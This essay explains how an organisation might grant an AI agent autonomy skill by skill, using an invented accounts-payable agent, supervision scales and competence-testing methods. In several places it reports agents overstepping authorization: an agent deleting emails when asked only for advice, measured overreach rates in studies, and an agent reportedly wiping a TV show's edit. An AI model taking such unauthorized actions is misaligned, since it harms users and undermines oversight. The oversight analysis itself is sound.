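# Deciding how finely to divide an AI agent's competence when granting autonomy skill by skill

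## What it means to grant an agent autonomy skill by skill

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to decide what to do next and then does it, for example by opening files, sending messages, changing records or running code. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, an agent's bad decision can do harm without anyone acting on it. Organisations that deploy agents therefore have to decide how closely people check the agents' work. They can set one degree of independence for the whole agent, or they can grant autonomy skill by skill, so that the agent does some kinds of work alone and a person approves the rest. To grant autonomy skill by skill, an organisation has to decide what counts as one skill. It could be "handles supplier invoices", "matches an invoice to an order" or "writes to the amount field", and each choice leads to a quite different grant of autonomy.

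"Agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which centers on accomplishing tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which centers on models directing their own processes and use of tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more plainly as a software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates in an environment and takes actions in it, which is enough for most purposes. The system acts through tools, which are functions the model can call, and each use of a tool is a tool call. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of agent products, included only those that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and could write to a computer as well as read from it.

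Developers also use "skill" to mean a portable package of knowledge that an agent can load. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes one version as a minimal bundle of intent, procedure, tools and checks that enables one coherent action. Installing such a package does not determine who supervises the work. "Unit of autonomy" is a more exact name for what an organisation grants. It means the smallest piece of work that the organisation authorizes, supervises and withdraws separately.

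### An invented accounts agent

In a hypothetical firm, the accounts department runs an agent. The agent and all figures in this example are also invented. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to the firm's order, edits supplier records, schedules payments and emails suppliers about discrepancies. A supplier record holds an address, a phone number and the bank account that the firm pays into. The finance manager is responsible for all of this work.

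### Competence, permission and authorization

Competence is how reliably the agent does a kind of work under stated conditions. Suppose it finds the right order for typed invoices from domestic suppliers 99 times in 100. The manager can infer little from this about how it would handle a handwritten bill in a foreign currency. Permission is what the software lets the agent do. Its login to the accounting system allows it to edit every field of a supplier record, including the bank account. Authorization is what the responsible person has agreed to let the agent do, and the finance manager has agreed only to let it correct addresses and phone numbers. The agent therefore has permission to change a bank account number and would probably type the new one correctly, but it is not authorized to do so.

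Older computer systems gave less reason to distinguish permission from authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on computer security, defines "authorize" as granting access to information; in such a system, the access list is the authorization. Agents, by contrast, receive much of their authority through ordinary sentences. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who asks her agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. She loses nothing important, since the deleted messages were promotions. The agent judged the emails well and had permission to delete them, but she had asked only for advice.

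Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of overstepping. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases, specified each task's instruction, completion criteria and unauthorized actions, and ran the tasks in an isolated test environment where the unauthorized actions were technically possible. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models and three software frameworks. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorized. That seems too strong, because every task is based on a case where an agent had already overstepped, and the design puts the agent under some pressure to do so again. A more important result for deciding what to grant is that the rate of finishing tasks and the rate of overstepping were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and framework. The model GLM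 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks but also had the three highest rates of finishing while overstepping, up to 24.8%. A firm that tests only whether an agent can do the work therefore can't infer that the agent will stay within its authorization.

Stating the authorization seems to help an agent stay within it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt declared what the user consented to. The agent exceeded the request 17.1% of the time without the declaration and never with it. Qu and colleagues draw a lesson for benchmark design, that spelling out the boundary removes the agent's need to infer it. A firm can also treat the result as a reason to write its authorizations down.

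### How closely a person checks

Authorization covers how independently an agent may act as well as what it may do. The finance manager may let the agent schedule payments but still want to see each one first. The supervision level of a unit is how closely a person checks it, from approving every action to reviewing samples afterwards. This level is set separately from permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes explicit that an actor may have permission to take part in an action and still face limits on how independently it proceeds.

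*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely, published in 1978. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues name five levels after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked.
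- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, takes some of the tasks and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives preferences and expert advice while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it hits a blocker it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or needs a signature on something consequential.
- As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

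The model, the tools and the computer stay the same when developers grant an agent autonomy skill by skill. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how independent an agent is, and that its independence need not rise with its ability. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator may run all day unwatched, while a far more capable agent may stop for advice at every step.

These roles describe a whole agent at work on a whole request, and Staufer and colleagues used them that way to help decide which products counted as agents. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) instead assigns a level to each skill, on the principle that "trust attaches to skills, not to agents." Its "trust gradient" has four levels. At *shadow*, the agent drafts an action but never carries it out. At *assist*, it acts once a person has approved the draft. At *autonomous-sampled*, it acts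 alone and a person spot-checks a fraction of the results. At *full*, it acts freely and people audit afterwards. One sales agent can therefore qualify leads (work out which prospects are worth pursuing) at full while it negotiates contracts at shadow. The level is stored in the header of the file that describes the skill. The agent cannot edit it, and ordinary code outside the model checks it before any external action goes through. Some actions, such as refunds above a threshold, always require human approval, whatever autonomy the agent has earned elsewhere.

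The trust gradient is a proposal without deployment data, and Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how an agent's results should move a skill up the scale. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, try to fill that gap with numerical rules for a similar per-skill scheme. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) sketches an everyday example, in which a software team lets an agent install routine updates to outside code libraries on its own because the test suite and a vulnerability scanner catch enough problems. Ordinary features get a review at the end, and a person must approve a plan before any change to the login system. After a quarter without incident on updates, the team revisits its settings.

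The two scales suit different sizes of unit. It makes sense to collaborate with an agent on a research report, but hardly on a single bank transfer. For a small unit, the main question is whether someone reviews the action before or after it happens, which is what the trust gradient measures.

### Why the size of the unit matters

Suppose the finance manager watches the agent match several hundred invoices, is satisfied, and grants it "accounts payable" as a single unit. She has now also let it change suppliers' bank accounts, which nobody tested. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is the standard warning against this. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly because that limits the damage from an accident or error. It also limits how privileged programs can interact, which leaves fewer programs to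 audit when someone suspects misuse. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access by default, because people will overlook some things in any large system. A coarse grant does the reverse, since it includes permission for whatever they overlooked.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly used its access to a production server to wipe a finished season. Few jobs on such a server would have required permission to delete that much.

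Least privilege alone would favour ever smaller units, down to the single tool call, but the work of managing them grows quickly. Each unit needs its own tests, its own authorization and someone to keep both current. Units might also be dangerous together, and *n* units form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The accounts agent's five kinds of work form 10 pairs, which become 190 if the firm splits each kind into four. With four supervision levels, five units allow 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations of settings.

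People also handle fine divisions badly. Feng and colleagues worry that users in the approver's role stop paying attention and approve whatever appears. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a person who has to translate his idea of what needs protecting into a radically different specification language will make errors. A finance manager, for example, thinks about paying approved bills, not about database calls. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper from ExxonMobil by Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), argues that lawyers and risk officers, as well as engineers, have to apply the scheme, and that they will apply it inconsistently or ignore it if it is too complex.

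Asking needless questions is probably a less serious problem than acting without permission. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies user complaints about agents and counts 276 reports of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 81 of agents asking when they should have just proceeded. These counts could exaggerate the difference, since people may be quicker to post about a lost file than about an unnecessary prompt.

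Testing small units also misses failures that appear only in the whole task, and more tests of the same kind will not find them. Suppose a supplier sends the same bill twice, once by post and once by email, under two invoice numbers. The agent reads both correctly, matches both to the correct order, and schedules both payments for the correct amount. It would pass every step in tests that present one invoice at a time, but the firm would pay twice. Zheng and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a system is more capable than its parts. Their system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its component agents rates as a "junior operator" on their capability scale, but together the components plan and carry out work at the level above, so they advise rating the assembled system and not its parts. Medical educators grant trainees independence in whole tasks, known as entrustable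 professional activities, so they face the same trade-off but start with large units.

### One level for the whole accounts agent

Zheng and colleagues nonetheless assign one authorized level to each system. They hold the drilling-data system one step below what it could technically do, because some of its repair jobs can corrupt other data if nobody oversees them. They limit a second system, which advises oil-field engineers, to recommendations. A single level set this way tends to reflect the system's riskiest task, which is prudent but too restrictive where most of the work is harmless. Zheng and colleagues seem to recognize this problem, since they expect individual workflows within the advisory system to move to higher levels as automatic checks mature for particular reversible sub-tasks.

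The problem is worse for the accounts agent because mistakes are much more serious in some of its five kinds of work than in others. The last column shows the levels a cautious manager might choose.

| Work | A likely mistake | Can the firm undo it? | Supervision level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading invoices | Wrong digit in an amount | Yes; it usually shows up at matching | Full |
| Matching to orders | Wrong order | Yes, until payment | Autonomous-sampled |
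| Editing supplier records | Wrong address, or wrong bank account | An address, yes; money sent to a wrong account, often not | Autonomous-sampled for addresses, shadow for bank accounts |
| Scheduling payments | Wrong amount or date | Until the money leaves | Assist |
| Emailing suppliers | A promise the firm did not mean to make | Only with an apology | Assist |

If the whole agent is set to assist and the firm handles 1,000 invoices a month, somebody has to approve 1,000 readings, 1,000 matches and 1,000 payments. That is about 140 items every working day, and the tired reviewer gives the rare change of bank account the same quick look as the rest. At full, the agent changes bank accounts on its own. Autonomous-sampled is between the two, but if the reviewer checks one action in twenty, any given bad change of account still has a 95% chance of going through unseen. At shadow, the firm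 is safe from the agent's actions, but its staff still do all the work by hand.

Even in the table, the row for supplier records needed more than one level of autonomy, because "edits supplier records" covers both a harmless correction and one of the most dangerous things the agent can do. The phrase had sounded like one kind of work when the firm described the job.

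## Choosing what to divide by: abilities, tasks, actions or conditions

"Edits supplier records" names a task, but the finance manager could also grant autonomy by ability ("anything that takes only reading and arithmetic"), by action ("any change to an address field") or by condition ("anything under $500"). Abilities help her predict where the agent will fail. People hand over tasks to each other, software can block actions, and conditions can limit any of the other three. She will probably need all four, because each divides the work differently.

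### Describing the job and describing the worker

O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, describes both jobs and the people who do them. O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* covers accounts payable clerks and lists 28 tasks, such as matching order forms with invoices. It also lists 15 abilities, including number facility (quick and correct arithmetic) and problem sensitivity (noticing that something is wrong or likely to go wrong), and four "work styles": cautiousness, integrity, attention to detail and dependability.

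Tasks describe the job and stay the same whoever does it, while abilities and work styles describe a person who could do it well. A firm can authorize an agent to match invoices on Monday and withdraw that permission on Friday. It can't authorize or withdraw problem sensitivity separately, because the agent brings whatever problem sensitivity it has to everything it does. So an ability can't be a unit of autonomy, but it can be a reason to expect the agent to handle a unit well.

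In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) separates an agent's mission, the goals it has to achieve, from its "faculties", the means for achieving them. He counts authority as a faculty although, unlike the reasoning powers, it has to come from someone else.

A single task can also require several abilities. Matching an invoice takes reading, some arithmetic and a judgement about whether "20 boxes" and "one pallet" are the same delivery. OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* tentatively places one O\*NET task for teachers, adapting methods and materials to students' needs, at level 5 of 5 for language, 5 for social interaction and 4 for problem solving. An AI system that fell well short on any one of the three would probably do the task badly.

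### Abilities, for prediction

Anyone predicting from abilities first has to decide what those abilities are. Psychologists traditionally derive them from data using factor analysis, in which they give many tests to many people and look for a few hidden factors that account for who does well at what. The ADeLe Team, an AI evaluation research group, points out that this method has produced conflicting answers for language models. One study found three factors, another found one, and the research organisation Epoch AI found two. A factor shows up only if the models differ in it, so the analysis misses any ability that all current models have or all lack. The set of models also changes every few months.

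In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead define the abilities in advance and rate every test question by how much of each it demands. They call the rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They started from an existing taxonomy that drew on human psychology, comparative cognition and AI. They kept seven broad capabilities that apply to language models and divided some of them to get 11 abilities, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and attention. They then added five fields of knowledge and two features that make a question harder without requiring any particular ability: how unusual it is, and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

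Each of these 18 scales runs from 0 to "5+" and has a rubric with three example questions per level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

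Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on these questions. For each scale, they took only the questions on which no other demand was higher, plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand, and fitted an S-shaped curve. They defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

A model's abilities and a task's demands are then on the same scales, so a firm can compare them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure because the task requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2, a shortfall that its surplus in the third ability doesn't offset.

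They also trained a classifier to predict from the demand levels whether a model would answer a question correctly. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing or always predicting the model's average score would give 0.5. The classifier scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the version of the paper in *Nature*, reports roughly 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably also AUROC, since the classifier scored 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

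This helps identify where a model is likely to fail, but it falls far short of what the finance manager needs. An ability score marks the level of demand at which a model fails half the time. She wants an agent that is right 99 times in 100, so she would have to read the curve at a much lower level. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions include few agent-like tasks, in which a system has to act, see what happens and adapt. The models they tested are now old.

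Their scale for length does matter for the accounts agent. Ten easy sums demand no more quantitative reasoning than one, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. If its errors are independent, an agent that matches 99% of invoices correctly will get through a batch of 50 without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

The OECD tried rating AI by task before it settled on capabilities. In July 2022 it asked 12 experts to rate how well AI could do 13 occupational tasks, and in a follow-up that September experts rated the same tasks capability by capability. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons for choosing capabilities. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, and a single task may need several skills that a new technique affects differently. A core group of 30 specialists helped develop nine scales, from language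 to robotic intelligence, with five levels each. They used test results where these existed and expert judgement elsewhere.

The nine scales are for ministries that want to know which occupations AI might change. The OECD describes them as "too broad for evaluating specific AI applications". *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) subtracts what AI can do from what each occupation requires and calls the difference a capability gap. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, bookkeeping and auditing clerks have a gap at or near zero. If the finance manager divided the work by ability alone, she might take this as a reason to give the accounts agent the clerk's entire job, including the bank accounts.

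None of the nine scales corresponds to the integrity and cautiousness in O\*NET's description of the clerk. Those are propensities, meaning what someone tends to do rather than what they can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities in AI too. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also support this, since agents that finished more tasks were no less likely to overstep their authorization.

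A firm doesn't need to spend long choosing a taxonomy. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice matters little as long as someone then checks how well the scales predict real results. The OECD's scales haven't had that check, because its experts assign levels to AI systems directly.

### Tasks, for delegation

People delegate by task because both sides can recognise a task's result. The finance manager can ask the agent to match this week's invoices and can tell whether it has done so.

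O\*NET's lists are a reasonable place to start, but a firm shouldn't copy its units from them. The clerk's 28 tasks include operating typewriters, and also complying with laws and company policies, which isn't something to hand over separately. They don't include changing a supplier's bank account, which a grant that followed the list would probably cover under something like keeping financial records. Job titles also hide differences. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises measures of AI's effect on work that use O\*NET and treat each occupation as a uniform bundle of tasks.

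In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) propose measuring an agent's autonomy by the most complex task it can complete on its own. They observe that an agent may fully automate a narrow task, such as writing a standard sorting routine, but only assist with a broader one, such as preparing a lecture on algorithms.

They start with recordings of agents at work. Software groups the individual clicks and keystrokes into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts of some titles, and groups those into larger pieces of work. A task's complexity, *k*, is the number of the smallest meaningful steps it contains. If SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is the success rate that the user requires, then

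autonomy = max { *k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H* }.

Suppose a user wants an agent to write a reinforcement learning algorithm and requires an 80% success rate. If agents fall short of that rate on programming tasks of that complexity, Wang and colleagues recommend splitting the work into simpler subtasks that agents can manage, such as writing one loop of the program.

Wang and colleagues measure autonomy separately for each kind of work, which suits an organisation that grants autonomy task by task, but their definition has some problems as a basis for granting it. Five subtasks that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 33% of the time if the failures are independent, so splitting a task helps only when somebody checks the pieces in between. Because the autonomy level is the highest number of steps at which an agent meets the threshold, an agent that meets it at eight steps but misses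 it at three still has a level of eight. This is plausible because Wang and colleagues found that agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly in simpler tasks. They also count steps without accounting for how much the steps depend on each other or how much the situation might change along the way, since benchmark descriptions rarely include either.

For the accounts agent, the biggest problem is that complexity has little to do with harm. Replacing one bank account number with another takes a step or two, so by this measure it is among the easiest things the agent does and would be among the first a firm let it do alone.

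Tasks also vary in how many skills they need. Wang and colleagues mapped tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET's work activities, such as getting information or working with computers, which they call skills. Of these tasks, 27.0% needed one skill and 32.6% needed four or more. Tasks that look similar in size on a list may therefore differ quite a lot in what the agent must be able to do.

### Actions, for enforcement

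Software can detect a tool call and block it, but it can't detect an ability or reliably identify the task an agent is working on. A call contains the tool's name and its arguments, which are the details the agent fills in. Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark that counts a response as correct only if both the tool and the arguments are right, and an organisation that restricts an agent's actions has to check both too. The accounts agent uses the same tool, "update supplier", to correct a phone number and to change a bank account. Only the argument that names the field differs, so a rule about the tool alone would either block both changes or allow both.

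Regulators also divide work by action when they care most about preventing harm, as Ontario does for health workers with its list of risky acts. This approach is appealing because a rule about actions still applies when the agent has misunderstood its task or a fraudster has misled it.

The drawback is that the call doesn't show why the agent is making it. A supplier that has changed banks might email its new account number, but a criminal could send the same kind of email in the supplier's name. The agent's call has the same form in both cases, and whether it should go through depends on what someone did beforehand to verify the request. Calls that send emails are harder still to control, because their main argument is free text. Software can easily block all outgoing emails, but blocking only those that promise a discount is harder.

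### Conditions, for limits

A condition such as "under $500" authorizes nothing until someone attaches it to a task or an action. Similarly, approval for a self-driving car may cover only certain roads and weather. Sifakis makes a related distinction between transient goals, which an agent reaches and then sets aside, such as answering a message, and invariant goals, which it has to respect the whole time, such as keeping a bank balance positive. Tasks mostly resemble transient goals, and conditions mostly resemble invariant ones.

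Conditions are useful because risk can vary more within a task than between tasks. Scheduling a $400 payment to a regular supplier is the same task as scheduling a $40,000 payment to a company the firm has never dealt with. Conditions on the amount and the type of supplier separate the two without changing how the task is described.

Conditions make much better limits when software can check them without relying on the agent's judgment. Software can read the amount in the call and look up whether the firm has paid this supplier before. Reversibility is harder to check because it can change from one day to the next, but a rule can take the time into account. "Unless something looks unusual" barely limits the agent if the agent itself decides what looks unusual.

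Adding conditions also multiplies the number of divisions quickly. Three yes-or-no conditions divide each task into eight versions, so the accounts agent's five tasks become 40. A firm would do well to add a condition only where it would supervise the two cases differently.

### The accounts agent, cut four ways

The table lists six things the accounts agent might do and classifies each by ability, task, action and condition. The abilities are rough judgements, not measurements.

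| What the agent does | Main abilities | Task | Action | Relevant condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects a supplier's phone number | Reading | Editing supplier records | Update supplier: phone field | Easy to undo |
| Changes a supplier's bank account after an email | Reading; judging whether the sender is genuine | Editing supplier records | Update supplier: bank field | Hard to undo once the firm has paid |
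| Schedules $400 for a regular supplier | Reading; arithmetic | Scheduling payments | Create payment | Small amount, known supplier |
| Schedules $40,000 for a new supplier | Reading; arithmetic | Scheduling payments | Create payment | Large amount, new supplier |
| Asks for a missing order number | Writing | Emailing suppliers | Send email | Commits the firm to nothing |
| Accepts a supplier's new payment terms | Writing; judging what the firm can accept | Emailing suppliers | Send email | Commits the firm |

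The six rows fall into three pairs by task, and in every pair a sensible manager would supervise one row much more closely than the other. The supplier-record rows differ in the field in the tool call. The payment rows share the same abilities, task and action, and differ only in the amount and the supplier. The email rows differ in principle by a condition, but software can't detect it from the tool call, so the firm needs a person to look at the drafts or a tool that can send only fixed templates.

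The abilities column is the least helpful for drawing these boundaries, but it connects rows that the other columns separate. Judging whether a sender is genuine matters as much for catching a fake invoice as for handling a change of bank account. If the agent does badly at one, the manager has a reason to worry about the other before anything goes wrong there.

### Delegate by task, predict by ability, enforce by action, limit by condition

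Each way of dividing the work can therefore have its own job. For payments, the finance manager might proceed as follows.

1. She writes down the task in words that she and her staff already use: "schedule payments for invoices that match an order."
2. She asks which abilities the task demands and where the agent seems weak, and uses the answer to choose test cases. If it reads tables poorly, she includes plenty of invoices with long tables.
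3. She has an engineer list the tool calls that the task needs and block the rest. Scheduling a payment requires reading a supplier's bank account but never changing it.
4. She adds the conditions under which the tests and the possible losses justify less supervision, such as payments under $500 to suppliers that the firm has paid before.

The resulting unit of autonomy is a task under stated conditions. Scheduling payments was at assist when the firm treated it as a single unit. The manager can now move the small, familiar payments to autonomous-sampled and keep approving the others herself.

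A drawback of this procedure is that it leaves the firm with several descriptions of the same work, which can become inconsistent. If a developer adds a "pay now" button to the accounting system, the list of actions is out of date even though the task description stays the same. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about translation also applies, since the manager writes the task, an engineer turns it into tool calls, and either can misunderstand the other. For an agent with three tools and one purpose, a list of allowed actions with a few conditions is probably enough.

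Prediction by ability is the weakest of the four steps. The firm has thousands of old invoices with known answers, and testing the agent on those will measure its skill at matching better than any profile of general abilities. Abilities are more useful where direct evidence is scarce. The firm may see only a handful of genuine bank account changes in a year, and an agent that is easy to fool in other settings shouldn't handle them alone.

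A more basic objection is that the tasks come from the way people divide up office work. A clerk who can match typed invoices can generally match scanned ones, so nobody lists them separately. An agent might do very well on typed invoices and badly on scanned ones, so the single task "matching invoices" could cover two quite different risks for the firm.

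## Checking whether the agent's competence really splits along those lines

The finance manager can check whether "matching invoices" is one kind of work for the agent by testing whether success on some invoices predicts success on the rest. Suppose she runs the agent on 1,000 old invoices and it matches 971 correctly. When she sorts the results by format, she finds that it got 891 of the 900 typed invoices right, or 99%, but only 80 of the 100 scanned ones. The overall rate of 97.1% describes neither group, so it makes sense for her to treat them as separate units and check the scanned invoices more closely. If both groups had come out near 97%, the split would have added another unit to maintain without any benefit.

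She will find only the differences she looks for. She could sort the same results by currency, supplier or length, but if her sample is small and she tries enough of these, some group will look bad by chance.

### Case specificity in medicine

Medical educators once hoped to find a general skill of diagnosis that they could teach and test. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and other researchers watched physicians and students examine standardized patients (actors trained to play a case) while thinking aloud. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, both groups formed one or a few hypotheses early on, then looked for information to confirm or refute them, but the physicians' hypotheses were better. Researchers also found that how well someone diagnosed one case did not predict how well they would diagnose another, an effect medical educators call case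 specificity. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka's *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) is the classic early work on the subject.

Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, describes doctors' inconsistent performance, even on problems with the same diagnosis, as the most reproducible result in the research. Gruppen attributes this to doctors relying mostly on knowledge of particular conditions and much less on general reasoning skill. Fatigue, stress and the patients they have just seen also affect their performance.

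Educators were slow to accept that clinical reasoning isn't one general skill. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who complained in 1985 that evaluators were still chasing the "chimera" of a general skill "despite a mind-numbing torrent of studies". The name probably didn't help, since "clinical reasoning" sounds like a single skill. "Matching invoices" does too, so it could mislead people about an agent's competence in the same way.

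The medical finding is about differences between people, though. A doctor who does better than her colleagues on a headache may do worse than them on chest pain. The finance manager has only one agent, so she can compare its success rates on different invoices but can't rank it against other agents. She could get closer to the medical test by running several models on the same invoices. If the models that do best on typed invoices also do best on scanned ones, she could use a new model's results on typed invoices to help predict how it will handle scans.

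### Uneven results from the same agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. If a manager had watched the agents monitor training runs and then granted them autonomy over "AI research" as a single unit, the agents would have failed at about three out of four inference and serving tasks.

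Some of that gap may come from the tasks rather than the agents. Serving jobs could be longer, and agents fail more often on longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they might hand over routine monitoring but only the hardest serving problems. But these effects would have to be very large to explain a gap of 54 percentage points.

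The pattern also changes quickly. In March, the success rates for the two lengths were 23% and 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the tasks they give agents since then, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. Even so, a division that matched the agents' strengths in March could easily be wrong by October.

Success on tests may also fail to predict success at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that benchmarks suggest models should complete 80% of the time with the length they manage inside AI companies. The benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier. Different ways of choosing tasks and counting successes probably also contribute, but the gap is large enough to give a firm another reason to test the agent on the firm's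 own invoices.

### Ten steps at 99%

Most units contain several steps, and an agent has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each of ten steps 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it completes all ten about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). To complete all ten 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.9% of the time.

Steps are independent if failing at one makes failing at another neither more nor less likely. Without independence, the success rate for the chain could be anywhere from 90%, if each of the ten steps fails on a different 1% of invoices, to 99%, if they all fail on the same 1%. Assuming independence gives a result close to the bottom of that range, so it is a fairly safe assumption as long as the 99% success rate for each step is accurate.

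In practice, failures tend to cluster, because some invoices are harder than others. Suppose the agent never fails on typed invoices but fails at each step on 10% of the scanned ones:

| Invoices | Share of total | Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Scanned | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The agent does better overall than the 90% expected if steps failed independently, but it gets about two in three scanned invoices wrong. Separating typed invoices from scanned ones would reveal this, but making each step its own unit wouldn't, because every step averages 99%.

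OpenAI's figures also suggest clustering. If a four-to-eight-hour task were two independent two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, a 46% success rate for each half would give 21% for the whole. The agents managed 35%. The same calculation with the March figures gives 5%, and the agents managed 13%. This pattern would appear if agents failed at every part of hard tasks and succeeded at every part of easy ones. It would also appear if agents corrected their own mistakes, or if researchers delegated a long task only when it looked manageable.

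The calculation is too optimistic when the 99% comes from testing each step alone on clean inputs. In a real chain, the agent works from its own earlier output, which may be correct but oddly formatted, and late steps come after a long conversation.

Assuming independence is much more dangerous for checks than for chains. Suppose the agent misreads 1% of amounts and a second agent reviews its readings. If the second agent independently misses 1% of errors, one amount in 10,000 will still be wrong after review. If both agents use the same model and misread the same smudges, it could be one in 100.

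### Whether skills combine

An agent that has two skills may not be able to use them together. Yu and colleagues tested this in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They picked several skills, such as using a metaphor, at random from a list and asked a language model to write a short text on a given topic that showed all of them. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five, so a model can't have been trained on most of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, while weaker models of the time managed fewer.

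Later theory suggests where to expect trouble. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) proposes that a model can combine two skills if it has learned the simpler skills both depend on and if the two appear together often enough in its training data, across enough different concepts. More advanced skills need to appear together more often. If this is right, the accounts agent could handle foreign-currency invoices and part deliveries well separately, yet do badly on a part delivery billed in a foreign currency, because few training documents contain both.

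This is a mathematical model, not an experiment on agents, but it suggests that the manager should test unusual combinations first. She might find candidates with a tool such as *SkillNet* (2026), which automatically maps how agents' skill packages depend on one another and which can be combined. The map doesn't measure how well a particular agent carries out a combination, so she would still have to test it.

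### Separating skills inside a network

A firm might hope to avoid some of this testing by using an agent that has only the skills its job requires. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two obstacles to building such an agent.

One obstacle is that a network may have to learn simpler skills before it can learn a harder one. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether certain positions held an odd or even number of ones. Four simple subtasks used four positions each, and a composite subtask used all 16 of those positions. Of 40 networks trained on all five subtasks, 27 learned the composite one within 2 billion examples, but none of the 40 trained on the composite subtask alone did.

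The other obstacle is that a trained network may not keep its skills in separate places. In a second experiment, Michaud and colleagues taught networks two composite skills built from different subtasks. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to the first skill and briefly retrained what was left. Often the network could still partly perform the second skill, even after they had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first. How entangled the skills were depended heavily on the random numbers used to start training, and in some networks the two could be separated cleanly. Michaud and colleagues could also separate the skills deliberately, by training the network further on the first skill with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer neurons. After that, they could no longer recover the second skill at all.

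They found signs of the same problem when they tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, into a specialist in Python code. After some retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no distinct set of "Python neurons", or at least none that their method could identify.

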